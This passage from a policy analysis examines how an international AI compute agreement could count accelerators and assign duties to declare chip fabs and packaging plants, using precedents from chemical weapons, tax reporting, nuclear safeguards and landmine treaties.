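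The new plants could also add another step to count. CoWoS has two main stages. A plant first mounts the dies on a silicon base, called an interposer, and then attaches the result to a larger substrate. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL will help build lines for the later stage, which would let TSMC focus more on the earlier one. TSMC and Amkor could then each report the same accelerator as a package. TSMC will also buy packaging and testing services from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). Amkor might list the packages as its plant's output, while TSMC listed them as goods sold.

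The interposers are also made from wafers. The Vanguard USA reports that GlobalFoundries plans to make them for TSMC in Malta, New York, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. A total of "wafers used in AI accelerators" would include both interposer and processor wafers, although the interposers do no computing.

### A fixed unit and matching records

An agreement can avoid most of these errors by choosing a unit of account, meaning one kind of item that states count at one point in production. The unit could be a tested accelerator as it leaves its last packaging plant. In the example, Taiwan would report 30,000 accelerators, and the United States would report 60,000 dies shipped and no accelerators. The dies would stay in the records as inputs but would not count toward the world total.

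Counting at the fab would be easier in some ways, because there are few fabs and inspectors would see the dies sooner. But the number of dies in an accelerator varies. The H100 has one processor die, Blackwell has two, and AMD's MI300X does its computing on eight smaller ones. A cap on dies would count one MI300X as eight H100s.

If the agreement counts finished accelerators, a state could stockpile tested dies and package them after leaving the agreement, so states should report their stocks of dies separately. Producers could also respond to a cap by putting more computing power into each package. The agreement could reduce that incentive by weighting each accelerator by its processing performance, as US export controls do.

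If each state has its own production quota, the agreement needs a rule assigning the 30,000 accelerators to one state's quota, because the unit of account doesn't determine which. They could count against the quota of the United States, where TSMC made the dies, or of Taiwan, where it packaged them. Without a rule, the same accelerators could count against both.

Shipping and receiving records connect one step to the next. For each batch, the Phoenix fab would record an identifying number, the date, the number of wafers and good dies, and the destination. The packaging plant in Taiwan would record what arrived under the same batch number. The inspectorate could then treat the US figure as the source of Taiwan's packages and not as extra output. It could also check the number of accelerators:

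accelerators finished = (dies in stock at the start + dies received − dies scrapped − dies in stock at the end) ÷ 2

Suppose the packaging plant began the quarter with no stock, received 60,000 dies, scrapped 1,000 and still had 9,000 at the end. It should have finished 25,000 accelerators, each with two dies. If it reported 22,000, then 6,000 dies would be unaccounted for, and inspectors could ask about them. Inspectors could also check the accelerator count against memory deliveries, since 25,000 Blackwell accelerators need 200,000 stacks of HBM.

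Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement defines a "shipper/receiver difference" as a mismatch between the sender's figure and the receiver's measurement. Such a difference can arise without cheating. If Phoenix recorded all 63,000 or so candidate dies before testing and Taiwan recorded only the 60,000 good ones, their counts would differ by about 3,000 even though no chips were missing. The AI agreement would have to specify whether states count dies before or after testing, and which plant's test is decisive.

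### Mismatches in chemical trade

The OPCW has the best record of what happens when two states report the same goods. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention declares how much of each listed chemical it traded with each other country in the previous year, and OPCW staff compare the importer's figure with the exporter's. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a "transfer discrepancy" arises when one state declares a trade above the threshold and the other doesn't declare it, or when both declare it but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

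The thresholds in OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* are the same as those for plant sites, so the Schedule 3 threshold is again 30 tonnes. If one state reported exporting 90 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other reported importing 65, the OPCW would not record a discrepancy, because the difference is only 25 tonnes.

Even with this allowance, most of the larger transfers don't match. The OPCW's latest figures, published in November 2025, cover trade in 2023. States declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, of which 807 were above the thresholds. Of those 807, 567 (about 70 per cent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. Four years earlier the proportion was almost the same, at 581 out of 817.

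Under the guidance, a state that receives a letter about a discrepancy chooses a cause from a standard list. If it admits a drafting error, its reply also amends its declaration. If a shipment left in December and arrived in January, the OPCW deducts it from the discrepancies in both years, and neither state has to amend anything. In October 2024, officials from 16 states met in Madrid to share ways of resolving discrepancies, according to a separate OPCW note (2025).

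These steps mainly address mismatches after they appear, so they may help states resolve more cases without reducing the number that arise. The OPCW's report on 2024 doesn't list how many of the 567 discrepancies the states resolved, and the figure doesn't seem to be published elsewhere.

The table sets some of the causes in the OPCW's guidance beside the errors that could arise in reports on AI chips.

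| Cause in chemical trade | Likely equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| One state reports tonnes and the other kilograms | One state reports wafers and the other dies |
| A state gives the weight of a whole mixture, not of the listed chemical in it | A state counts every die on a wafer, including the faulty ones |
| A shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next | Wafers leave Phoenix in December and reach Taiwan in January |
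| A state applies its reporting threshold to each trader, not to the national total | A state leaves out small packaging companies |
| The exporter names a transit country as the destination | The fab names a distribution centre, not the packaging plant |

Some of the causes are ordinary. The guidance warns that "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Another example closely resembles the problem with dies and packages. One state reports exporting 58 tonnes of a mixture, while its partner reports importing the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but comparing the reports produces three discrepancies from one trade.

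Reporting is much better for transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous ones listed. Both the sender and the receiver notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiver reported the other one. Both states normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each Schedule 1 shipment, whereas for the other schedules they report only annual totals. The small number of shipments must also help. The OPCW doesn't say whether the quantities agreed. Still, this is good evidence for matching AI chips batch by batch. There would be many more than 29 chip shipments a year, but they would move between a small number of plants that already track their wafers by batch.

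### Double counting in company profits

Research on tax avoidance shows what can go wrong when analysts add up figures from inside a company. Earlier estimates of the revenue that governments worldwide lose when multinationals move profit to tax havens ranged from $80 billion to $280 billion a year, according to Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*. Several influential studies relied on US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) surveys of American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

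Blouin and Robinson (2019) argued in *Double counting accounting* that these studies had counted some of the profit more than once. Suppose a German factory earns $100 million and belongs to a Dutch holding company, which belongs to an American parent. The factory reports the $100 million as profit, and under the accounting method used in the BEA data, the holding company also includes it in its own income. A researcher who adds up the foreign subsidiaries' profits gets $200 million, half of it apparently earned in the Netherlands. Each additional holding company in the chain would include the same profit again.

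Blouin and Robinson concluded that this double counting had inflated the earlier estimates of profit shifting. The Tuck School of Business describes the overstatement as vast, but Robinson teaches there, so the school is not an independent judge. In a later version of the paper, Blouin and Robinson (2020) blamed researchers' misunderstanding of the data and warned that the problem could extend to other country-level figures on multinationals, since all of them depend on accounting conventions.

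Other researchers used newer data from the country-by-country reports that large multinationals file with tax offices. Tax Justice Network's *SOTJ 2020 Methodology* (2020) argued that these reports avoid double counting of revenue and probably of most profit. It made an exception for dividends paid between companies in the same group, because companies had no instructions on how to report them. It also left out "stateless" entities, which have no tax residence in any country.

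The newer reports could therefore have the same fault, at least for dividends, and later work has treated the risk as real. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2026) addresses double counting in each of its data sources, and Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) corrects for dividends in the earlier years of its country-by-country data. The newer reports seem to have reduced double counting but not eliminated it.

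The same error could easily arise with wafer capacity in joint ventures. TSMC might report all of the 480,000 wafers a year planned for Dresden, because it controls the plant, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP each report their 10 per cent share. The four reports would then add up to 624,000 wafers a year. An agreement could prevent this by having each plant's operator report the whole capacity once and list the owners' shares separately, for information only.

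Double-counted wafer capacity is easier to correct than double-counted profit, though, because inspectors can visit Dresden and count the machines. A company can record profit in a country where it makes nothing, and most economists see only published totals, so they can't follow one company's profit up the chain of owners. An inspectorate with a list of sites would find the duplicate capacity much sooner. The overstatement Blouin and Robinson found is therefore a poor guide to the likely size of the error in chip declarations.

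Wafer capacity is harder to compare than profits, which analysts can convert into dollars, because wafers differ in size. Older fabs use 200 mm wafers, which have four-ninths of the area of a 300 mm wafer, and large chipmakers often convert their group totals into 300 mm equivalents. A plant that starts 90,000 of the smaller wafers a month would add 40,000 to its parent's total. An inspectorate that didn't know about the conversion might think the two figures referred to different plants.

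## How a plant comes to be declared by no one

An inspectorate that receives two declarations of one plant can compare them. If no party has a duty to declare a plant, the inspectorate gets no figure for it, and nobody breaks a rule by leaving it undeclared. Most of these gaps depend on which states join. A territorial rule misses plants in states outside the agreement, and an ownership rule misses plants whose parent companies are based outside it. If an agreement used both rules, no party would have a duty to declare a plant only if its host state and its parent company's state both stayed out.

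The number of plants that at least one rule reaches is

covered by either rule = host-covered + parent-covered − covered by both

A host-covered plant is in a state that has joined the agreement, and a parent-covered plant belongs to a company based in such a state. The formula subtracts the plants that meet both conditions because they would otherwise be counted twice. The table applies the formula to the ten plants under three possible sets of member states, assuming that the agreement covers all ten plants and traces ownership to the ultimate parent.

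| Plant | US and China only | US, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany | US, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | Host | Host | Both |
| TSMC Kumamoto | Neither | Host | Both |
| TSMC Dresden | Neither | Host | Both |
| Samsung Taylor | Host | Both | Both |
| Micron, Taiwan | Parent | Parent | Both |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Parent | Both | Both |
| SK Hynix Indiana | Host | Both | Both |
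| Samsung Xi'an | Host | Both | Parent |
| SK Hynix Wuxi | Host | Both | Parent |
| SK Hynix Dalian | Host | Both | Parent |
| **Host-covered** | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| **Parent-covered** | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| **Covered by both** | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| **Covered by either** | 8 | 10 | 10 |

If the agreement began with only the United States and China, which lead it in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two rules together would cover 6 + 2 − 0 = 8 plants. They would not cover Kumamoto or Dresden, because Japan, Germany and Taiwan would not be members. Kumamoto would be covered if Japan joined, and Dresden if Germany joined. Both would be covered if Taiwan joined, because TSMC owns both plants.

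Counting plants overstates how much these two gaps matter in 2026. Kumamoto's first fab and the Dresden plant use older processes. The United States is either the host or the parent state of all five plants that clearly contribute to AI chips, so the two rules together would cover all five even if it were the only party. The Kumamoto gap will become serious in 2028, when TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in the second fab there.

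If Japan, South Korea and Germany joined as well, but Taiwan didn't, the two rules together would cover 9 + 7 − 6 = 10 plants. A territorial rule alone would miss Micron's lines in Taiwan, and an ownership rule alone would miss all three TSMC plants. If Taiwan joined and China didn't, the two rules together would cover 7 + 10 − 7 = 10 plants. The ownership rule alone would cover all ten, because all four parent companies would be based in parties, while the territorial rule alone would miss the three Korean memory fabs in China.

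A party may have to declare a plant that it cannot let anyone check. Inspectors could enter only plants whose host state is a party, which number six, nine and seven under the three memberships. With China outside the agreement, South Korea would have to declare Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from whatever records the plants sent to head office, and Chinese law could block those transfers. With Taiwan outside, the United States could open the Phoenix fab to inspectors, but no party could order TSMC's headquarters to produce its order book.

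### Plants whose host and parent are the same state

The ten plants are a favourable sample because each has two states that might declare it, while most of the world's AI chip capacity has only one. Taiwan is both the host and the parent state of TSMC's fabs there, so if it stays out of the agreement, neither the territorial rule nor the ownership rule covers them.

In the earlier hypothetical example, if every country hosting TSMC's foreign plants joined the agreement, it would cover all those plants but only 10,000 of the company's 100,000 wafers a month. If South Korea were absent, the count of memory would have a similarly large gap, because Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM mainly at home. If China were absent, the ownership rule would still cover the Korean flash and DRAM fabs there, but not the Chinese-owned fabs that make China's own AI processors.

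The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the research group behind the draft agreement, argues that an agreement can work without every country, because no country outside a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That is plausible if "close allies" includes Taiwan, but otherwise the main producer of AI processors would be outside the coalition. The team does name Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players, because both control crucial parts of the supply chain.

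The draft pressures non-parties by cutting off their supplies. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need authorisation to sell them other chips made at 28 nm or better. If the Netherlands joined and Taiwan did not, ASML would need special permission to ship a lithography machine to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. This threat would be strong against a country trying to build its first advanced fab, but much harder to use against Taiwan, because Nvidia and its customers in party states depend on TSMC's fabs there.

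Parties could partly make up for an undeclared fab by counting the chips they import from it. The draft's registers of chip clusters would include an accelerator made in Taiwan and installed in Texas. They would not include accelerators that stayed in Taiwan, whether in use or unsold, or that were sold to another non-party. An inspectorate relying on imports would therefore know only the minimum that Taiwan had made, while checking a production cap requires the total.

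Companies and governments could also use states outside the agreement to avoid declaring a plant. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a party could secretly move AI research to a non-party state. Under a territorial rule, a party could secretly move a packaging plant there too. Under an ownership rule, a company could sell the plant to an owner based in a non-party state. The limits on equipment sales would make either step slower and easier to notice, but would have little effect on machines already in place.

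### Taiwan's standing and the nuclear arrangement

Taiwan has its own government, army and customs service, but few states recognise it as a state. The People's Republic of China has never controlled the island but claims sovereignty over it, and has tried for decades to isolate it internationally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community*. Taiwan therefore can't simply sign most treaties. The existing workarounds differ in how much Beijing would have to accept.

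Scher and colleagues propose to copy the nuclear case. Taiwan's government, formally the Republic of China, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA too. Its authorities have continued to follow the treaty's rules for states without nuclear weapons, and the United States treats them as bound by the treaty.

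Inspections had already begun by then. An agreement for Taiwan's research reactor entered into force in October 1969, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out an agreement among the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States. That agreement builds on a 1955 one under which the United States helped Taiwan with civilian nuclear technology. Supplier countries commonly kept a right to check how a buyer used what they sold, and a safeguards transfer agreement transfers that checking to the IAEA.

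The arrangement outlasted the end of US diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979. Taiwan has no seat at the IAEA, but inspectors do visit its plants. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, in *IAEA*, describes continuing cooperation on routine and unannounced inspections. Since 1995 the commission has kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's representative office in Austria as a liaison. Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020), an opinion piece in favour of membership, describes Taiwan as under the IAEA's highest standard of safeguards.

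An AI agreement could follow the same steps. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan use American and Dutch machines, so the supplier governments could make reporting a condition of further sales and transfer the right to check those reports to the agreement's technical body. Taiwan would collect the figures and let the inspectors in. It could also publicly declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement, as Scher and colleagues suggest. The technical body would still need authority to accept Taiwan's reports, so a declaration alone would not be enough.

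China would have more power over this arrangement than it had over the nuclear one. It joined the IAEA only in 1984, when inspections in Taiwan were long established, but under the draft AI agreement it can veto decisions by the technical body. It would probably object to any new text with Taiwan as a signatory, and to the United States acting as Taiwan's sponsor. A compromise on names is possible. A 2025 IAEA report adds "And Taiwan, China" in one footnote and includes another footnote explaining that its wording implies no opinion on the legal status of any territory.

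Taiwan would object too. The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and give their approval before a training run above a set size can begin. Under the rules as written, Taiwan would have to admit officials of a government that threatens it with force, and those officials could stop a Taiwanese company's training run. The rules for inspecting fabs don't exist yet, but TSMC would be very unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors on its most advanced lines. Taiwan might agree if it could refuse individual inspectors, as states can under the nuclear model.

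### The chemical and trade models

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent arrangement. Only states can join, so Taiwan is outside it and the OPCW does not inspect Taiwan's plants. Taiwan has a large chemical industry, and its government has said that it will respect the convention's aims. Since 2000, the convention has barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it, so exporters have to work out whether Taiwan counts as such a state.

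Beijing has little reason to object to this outcome, since it gives Taiwan no international role. The convention can be useful without Taiwan, which accounts for a small part of the world's chemical production. But an AI agreement that left out TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would miss most of the chip output it was supposed to count.

The World Trade Organization is a better model for full participation. Its rules let a "separate customs territory" join if it has full autonomy over its external trade, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, about three weeks after China. Beijing accepted this because China joined first and the name did not imply statehood. Some fisheries agreements make a similar allowance. Taiwan takes part in the western and central Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity" and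 reports its catches there alongside China.

An AI agreement could be open to any customs territory that controls its own exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan does, so it would qualify. Beijing would probably reply that trade and fisheries are economic matters, whereas an agreement with inspections, sanctions and possible sabotage of illegal AI projects is a security treaty, which only states should join. The draft gives most decisions to the Executive Council, so an ordinary party has many duties and little power. That might soften Beijing's objection, but it would also make membership less attractive to Taipei.

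The nuclear model seems the most likely of these to bring inspectors into Taiwan's fabs, because Beijing has already tolerated it for over 40 years. This judgement could easily be wrong, since Beijing may react differently when the industry being inspected is much more valuable.

### Whether Beijing could declare Taiwan's plants

China could try to fill the gap by declaring Taiwan's fabs as its own under either a territorial or an ownership rule, so choosing an ownership rule doesn't avoid the dispute over Taiwan's status. If the other parties accepted China's claim, a territorial rule would make China the host of Micron's lines, raising the territorial count for the membership without Taiwan from nine to ten. Under an ownership rule, TSMC would be a Chinese company, and the parent-covered count would rise from seven to ten.

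In either case the declaration would contain very little. Beijing could copy locations and processes from TSMC's press releases, but it couldn't order TSMC to hand over output figures, and it couldn't admit inspectors to a fab in Hsinchu. Accepting the declaration would also commit other parties to a position on Taiwan's sovereignty, which many of them have deliberately left vague.

China might not want the duty to declare TSMC's fabs, because it would then be the party in breach whenever TSMC exceeded a production cap or refused an inspection. It might prefer to state its claim to Taiwan in a footnote and leave the reporting to someone else, which is roughly what happens at the IAEA.

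Drafters could make a symbolic filing harder by placing the duty to declare on the authorities that actually administer the place where the plant stands. They could list the plants by address in an annex and add a clause stating that the agreement does not affect any territorial claim. US documents on nuclear cooperation already refer to "the authorities on Taiwan" and avoid calling them a government. This wording would not settle whether Taiwan takes part, but it would stop a declaration without data from counting as coverage.

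### American landmines in states party to the Mine Ban Treaty

Even a host state that has joined can deny that the duty applies, as happened with landmines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 requires each party to report and destroy antipersonnel mines that it owns or possesses, or that are "under its jurisdiction or control". The United States never joined, but its forces stored mines at bases in countries that had.

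Human Rights Watch's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002) gives the numbers for five of those countries: 123,000 in Norway, 115,000 in Japan, 112,000 in Germany, 11,000 in Qatar and 10,000 on the British-controlled island of Diego Garcia. In total, 371,000 mines were in the territory of states that had banned them. The United States was not a party to the treaty, so it had no duty to report any of them.

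Three of the host states, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, where about 237,000 of the mines were stored, denied that the mines were under their jurisdiction or control. The British government said so in writing and added that it therefore had no duty to destroy them. Qatar made no public comment at first, but by the time of Landmine Monitor (2004), the yearly survey by the campaign against landmines, it had informally taken the same position. Italy, Norway and Spain asked the United States to remove its mines, and it did. Norway's agreement with the United States set the removal deadline at 1 March 2003, the date by which Norway had to destroy all mines under its own jurisdiction or control.

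Tajikistan was the only party to declare a foreign stockpile in its treaty report. It reported about 18,200 mines held by Russian forces on its territory, even though they were outside its jurisdiction or control, according to Landmine Monitor's *Tajikistan Mine Ban Policy*. Tajikistan has repeated in its reports since 2003 that talks with Russia to complete the data are "currently underway", and the Landmine Monitor entry, last updated in December 2019, mentions no result. A host state can report a foreign stockpile it doesn't control, but it may not be able to keep the figure current.

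After large movements of equipment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Landmine Monitor could no longer confirm where the undeclared US mines were stored abroad or how many there were. US Army engineers had already taken mines to Albania in 1999, most of them from units based in Germany. Regular declarations would at least have required the host governments to record that a stock had shrunk.

This kind of denial would be less plausible for a commercial fab. American forces abroad operate under special agreements that limit the host's authority over their property. TSMC has no such protection in Kumamoto, where Japanese inspectors, tax officials and police can exercise their normal powers, so Japan could not credibly deny jurisdiction over the plant. A closer parallel would be an AI data centre that a non-party's armed forces ran at a base on a party's territory. The draft by Scher and colleagues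 requires each party to declare chip clusters "within their jurisdiction", so the host could answer as Germany did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem more directly. A party must report chemical weapons on its territory that another state owns, even if they are in a place under the other state's jurisdiction. An AI agreement could likewise make the host report any covered plant or cluster on its territory, whoever controls it. The host's report might contain only an address and an estimate, as Tajikistan's did, but inspectors would know to ask about the site.

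### Joint ventures, sales and contract packagers

A plant can go undeclared even without a dispute over territory. Under an ownership rule, this can happen when a joint venture has no majority owner. If TSMC cut its stake in ESMC, the Dresden operator, from 70 to 45 per cent by selling shares to a new investor, ESMC would become its own ultimate parent under the 50 per cent test, and the parent state would change from Taiwan to Germany. If Taiwan had joined the agreement and Germany hadn't, the sale would take the plant off the list even though its operations hadn't changed.

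Requiring an owner to hold more than 50 per cent also avoids assigning an equal partnership to two states, but leaves it unassigned. The Japanese flash maker Kioxia and the American firm SanDisk own much of the equipment at their shared fabs in Japan through ventures in which Kioxia has 50.1 per cent and SanDisk 49.9. If Kioxia sold SanDisk a tenth of a percentage point, neither would have a majority. A test of actual control might still find one controlling owner, or it might find that the partners controlled the venture jointly. An agreement needs a rule for joint control, such as treating the partner that runs the plant as the controlling owner.

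A plant can also go undeclared during a sale. SK Hynix bought Intel's flash business in two stages. It took over the Dalian factory in December 2021, but until March 2025 Intel kept the staff who ran it and the rights to the wafer technology, and continued to make wafers there. Under an ownership rule, South Korean officials could have argued for more than three years that Intel operated the plant, while US officials argued that SK Hynix owned it.

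Even a quick sale can leave output unreported. Suppose a plant that starts 20,000 wafers a month is sold on 1 July. The seller's state files only for plants that its companies own at the end of the year, and the buyer's state files only for output since the purchase. Nobody reports the 120,000 wafers started from January to June. The agreement could prevent this by giving each plant a permanent identifying number and requiring the seller's state to report output up to the date of sale.

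Thresholds create a similar problem when two operators share a site. If the duty began at 10,000 wafer starts a month and each operator started 8,000 wafers, neither would have to report, although the site started 16,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its production thresholds to plants and sites, so ownership has less effect on what must be declared. A chip agreement would also need to combine the wafer starts of all lines at one address, even when the lines belonged to different companies.

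Contract packagers are easy to overlook because they don't design, own or sell the chips they handle. A designer sends them dies and memory and pays for the work. If the duty fell on "manufacturers of AI chips", the packager could call itself a service company, and the designer could say it has no plant. The duty should therefore fall on whoever operates the packaging line, regardless of who owns the chips.

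Which countries join the agreement matters more for packaging companies than for leading-edge fabs, because packaging plants are spread over more countries. ASE, the largest packaging company, is Taiwanese and has a plant in Penang, Malaysia. If neither Taiwan nor Malaysia joined, no party would have to declare that plant under either the territorial or the ownership rule. This gap would matter only if the plant could package AI accelerators, but a packaging company can install a new line in an existing building much faster than a chipmaker can build a fab.

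The draft by Scher and colleagues would reveal some of these changes through equipment sales. It defines chipmaking equipment to include machines for testing, assembly and advanced packaging, and it requires the whole Executive Council to consent to any sale or transfer of such equipment, even within one party. The technical body would therefore learn when a packager in a party bought new machines, but not about machines that packagers already owned when the agreement began, so the annex would have to require an inventory of those too.

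## Rules that give both states a duty

When some states stay outside an agreement, the territorial rule misses plants in those states, and the ownership rule misses plants owned by their companies. Giving both the host state and the owner's state a duty to declare would cover many of these plants, but it would create a second set of filings to reconcile with the first. Negotiators have faced this problem in chemical disarmament, corporate tax and European nuclear safeguards, and divided the work differently in each.

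### Plants that once made chemical weapons

*Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, requires each party to declare every chemical weapons plant that it has owned or possessed since 1946, and every one in a place under its jurisdiction or control. Japan, for example, declared the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin plant, although the Japanese government never owned it. If one state owned a plant in another and the host's laws applied there, both would have to declare it.

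Under a separate clause, the host must also report a plant that another state owns and that lies in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control, such as a foreign military base. According to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, this report needs the same contents as an ordinary declaration, including the owners, the operators and the production capacity. The host must arrange with the other state to have this information filed. If it can't, it must give its reasons.

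These clauses don't make a government responsible for a private company's foreign plant. An AI agreement could extend the owner's duty to the company's parent state, and then the United States and Taiwan would each have to fully declare TSMC's plant in Phoenix. But Article III has no rule for choosing between two figures for the same plant. Chemical inspectors could manage without such a rule because they were going to visit every plant and see it destroyed or converted, but a cap on AI chips needs a single output figure for each plant every year.

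### Japanese weapons in China

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives two states a duty when one has abandoned chemical weapons on the other's territory without its consent. Under the convention's *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, both must submit all available relevant information within 30 days of joining, including the location, type, quantity and condition of the weapons. A state that later discovers more has 180 days to report them. The OPCW inspects the weapons and, if necessary, establishes who left them there. Either state can take a dispute over the OPCW's findings to its Executive Council.

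The two states have different forms, and Evans reproduces early drafts of both in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1997). The abandoning state would give the year of production, the chemical's original purity and the design of the detonator. The host would give the date of discovery, the weapon's present condition and how easily people could reach it. Both would give the number of weapons, but otherwise each government would report what it was more likely to know.

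The OPCW can match the forms by location. Under OPCW's *Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008), both states should use a separate form for each location and give coordinates to the nearest second (about 31 metres of latitude). The coordinates should refer to a particular feature, such as a site entrance. However, a state may give either where the weapons were abandoned or where they are now stored, so two correct forms could show different locations. A chip plant doesn't move, but a large fab is far more than 31 metres across, so two governments could still give different coordinates by choosing different gates.

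Evans reports that before the declarations began, China put the number of weapons in Jilin province at 1.8 million and Japan put it at 700,000. Japan had dug up about 450 weapons from one cubic metre of ground and 465 from another, and extrapolated from those counts. It had few records because its forces burned documents before surrendering in 1945.

The two governments now work from joint investigations. Under a plan in OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), China tells Japan about possible weapons, and Japan investigates them and declares those it confirms. This explains how their declarations at the end of 2024 could differ by only 12 items out of more than 153,000. By 31 January 2026 the declared total had reached 174,417, of which Japan had destroyed 149,378, or 86 per cent, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the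 Executive Council* (2026). The declared total for all of China is a quarter of Japan's old estimate for Jilin alone and a tenth of China's old estimate for Jilin. The true number may be much higher, because excavation continues.

Japan had a financial reason to dispute China's finds, since it pays for the whole operation. The Government of Japan's *Japan's Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2023) puts Japan's spending at about €3.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2021, with another €488 million budgeted for 2022. If Japan spent the full 2022 budget, its total spending came to about €54,000 for each weapon destroyed by April 2023. The near-perfect match is therefore good evidence that joint counting can work between governments with opposed interests, though it is poor evidence that two separate filings would agree.

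The close match hasn't prevented quarrels either. In November 2026, China said at an event it hosted in The Hague that Japan had missed four deadlines for destroying the weapons and might miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times. A Chinese diplomat also asked Japan for accurate information on burial sites. Japan's government had already said in its 2023 paper that it had given China everything available, including wartime deployment records, depot locations and interviews with former soldiers. China can't check whether Japan has more. A duty to report "all available" information invites this dispute, which an AI agreement could avoid by listing the exact items each state must file.

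Japan is also the only state to have made such a declaration about weapons abroad. OPCW records show that four states have reported abandoned weapons on their own territory, so in three of the four cases only the host filed. The other abandoning states may be unknown or outside the convention. Even so, the host's duty has produced declarations much more reliably than the owner's.

### The tax report that has a substitute

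Large multinationals' country-by-country tax reports also involve two governments, but normally only the parent company's government can require a filing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets many international tax standards, published a model law for these reports in 2015. Under it, a group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million files one report through its ultimate parent within 12 months of the end of its financial year. The tax authority in the parent's country then sends copies to partner countries where the group has subsidiaries or branches.

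A host can require a local subsidiary to file the group's report in only three situations:

- The parent has no duty to file at home.
- The two countries have a tax agreement that allows automatic exchange, but no working arrangement for exchanging these reports.
- The arrangement exists, but the parent's country has suspended it improperly or persistently fails to send reports, and the host has told the subsidiary so.

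One late report is therefore not enough. The second condition also has a gap, because two countries with no underlying tax agreement don't meet it. In that case, if the parent has filed at home, the host gets no report from anyone. A group can often avoid local filing by choosing a subsidiary in another country as a "surrogate parent" to file for the whole group.

No public count of local filings seems to exist, so it is hard to judge how well the fallback works. Companies have tried to avoid it. The US requirement began six months later than the rules in many other countries, so the foreign subsidiaries of some American groups would have had to file locally for those six months. The US tax authority let the parents file early voluntarily, and the OECD asked other countries to accept those reports. The United States never adopted local filing, so it can't use it to get TSMC's group report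 from the Arizona subsidiary.

The order suits tax because head office combines the group's accounts. For a chip plant, the host state should come first because it controls access to the site. But in both cases, one government can have the main duty, with another taking over under conditions that everyone knows in advance.

### The division between Euratom and its members

A third approach gives each authority different items to report. In the EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), thirteen European states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) divided their declarations to the IAEA as follows.

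| Who reports | Main items |
|---|---|
| Each state | Nuclear research, factories for specified nuclear equipment, equipment exports, ten-year plans |
| Euratom | Uranium and thorium mines, some raw nuclear material, material exempt from safeguards |
| Both | Buildings on each site, some nuclear waste |

The division of duties broadly follows existing responsibilities. Euratom already kept accounts of its members' nuclear material and had its own inspectors, while national governments knew more about their countries' research and industrial plans. Each state must still give the IAEA access to its sites. For most visits that involve nuclear material, the IAEA notifies both the state and Euratom, and both can send representatives on the visit.

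For the Dresden plant, an agreement could likewise have Germany report capacity and output, and Taiwan report the plant's customers and any orders that TSMC moved to or from other fabs, so that no figure was reported twice. But if Taiwan did not join, nobody would report the customers or the moved orders, whereas if Germany had to declare everything, it would at least report whatever customer information it could get. The European protocol avoids this weakness because Euratom and all thirteen states signed it together.

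There is less reason to give the European Union a share of the declaration, because the European Commission does not keep continuous accounts of chip production like those Euratom keeps of nuclear material. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission ask chipmakers about production during a declared supply crisis. If the EU later introduced regular reporting, the Commission could take on part of the declaration.

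The protocol's export rule would also need changing. Under it, states report equipment exports only when the goods leave the Community. If an AI agreement copied that wording, dies sent from Dresden to a packaging plant in Portugal would be missing from the shipping records that connect dies to finished accelerators.

### A combined rule

The rule below draws on all three systems. No government or published proposal has put it forward, and the 60-day limit is only a suggestion.

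1. The host files a full declaration of every covered plant on its territory, whoever owns it.
2. The parent state files a short list of the covered plants that its companies control abroad. It gives each plant's address, operator, ultimate parent and any change in control, but no capacity or output.
3. The international body gives each site a permanent identifier, and both states use it.
4. Only the host's figures enter the world total.
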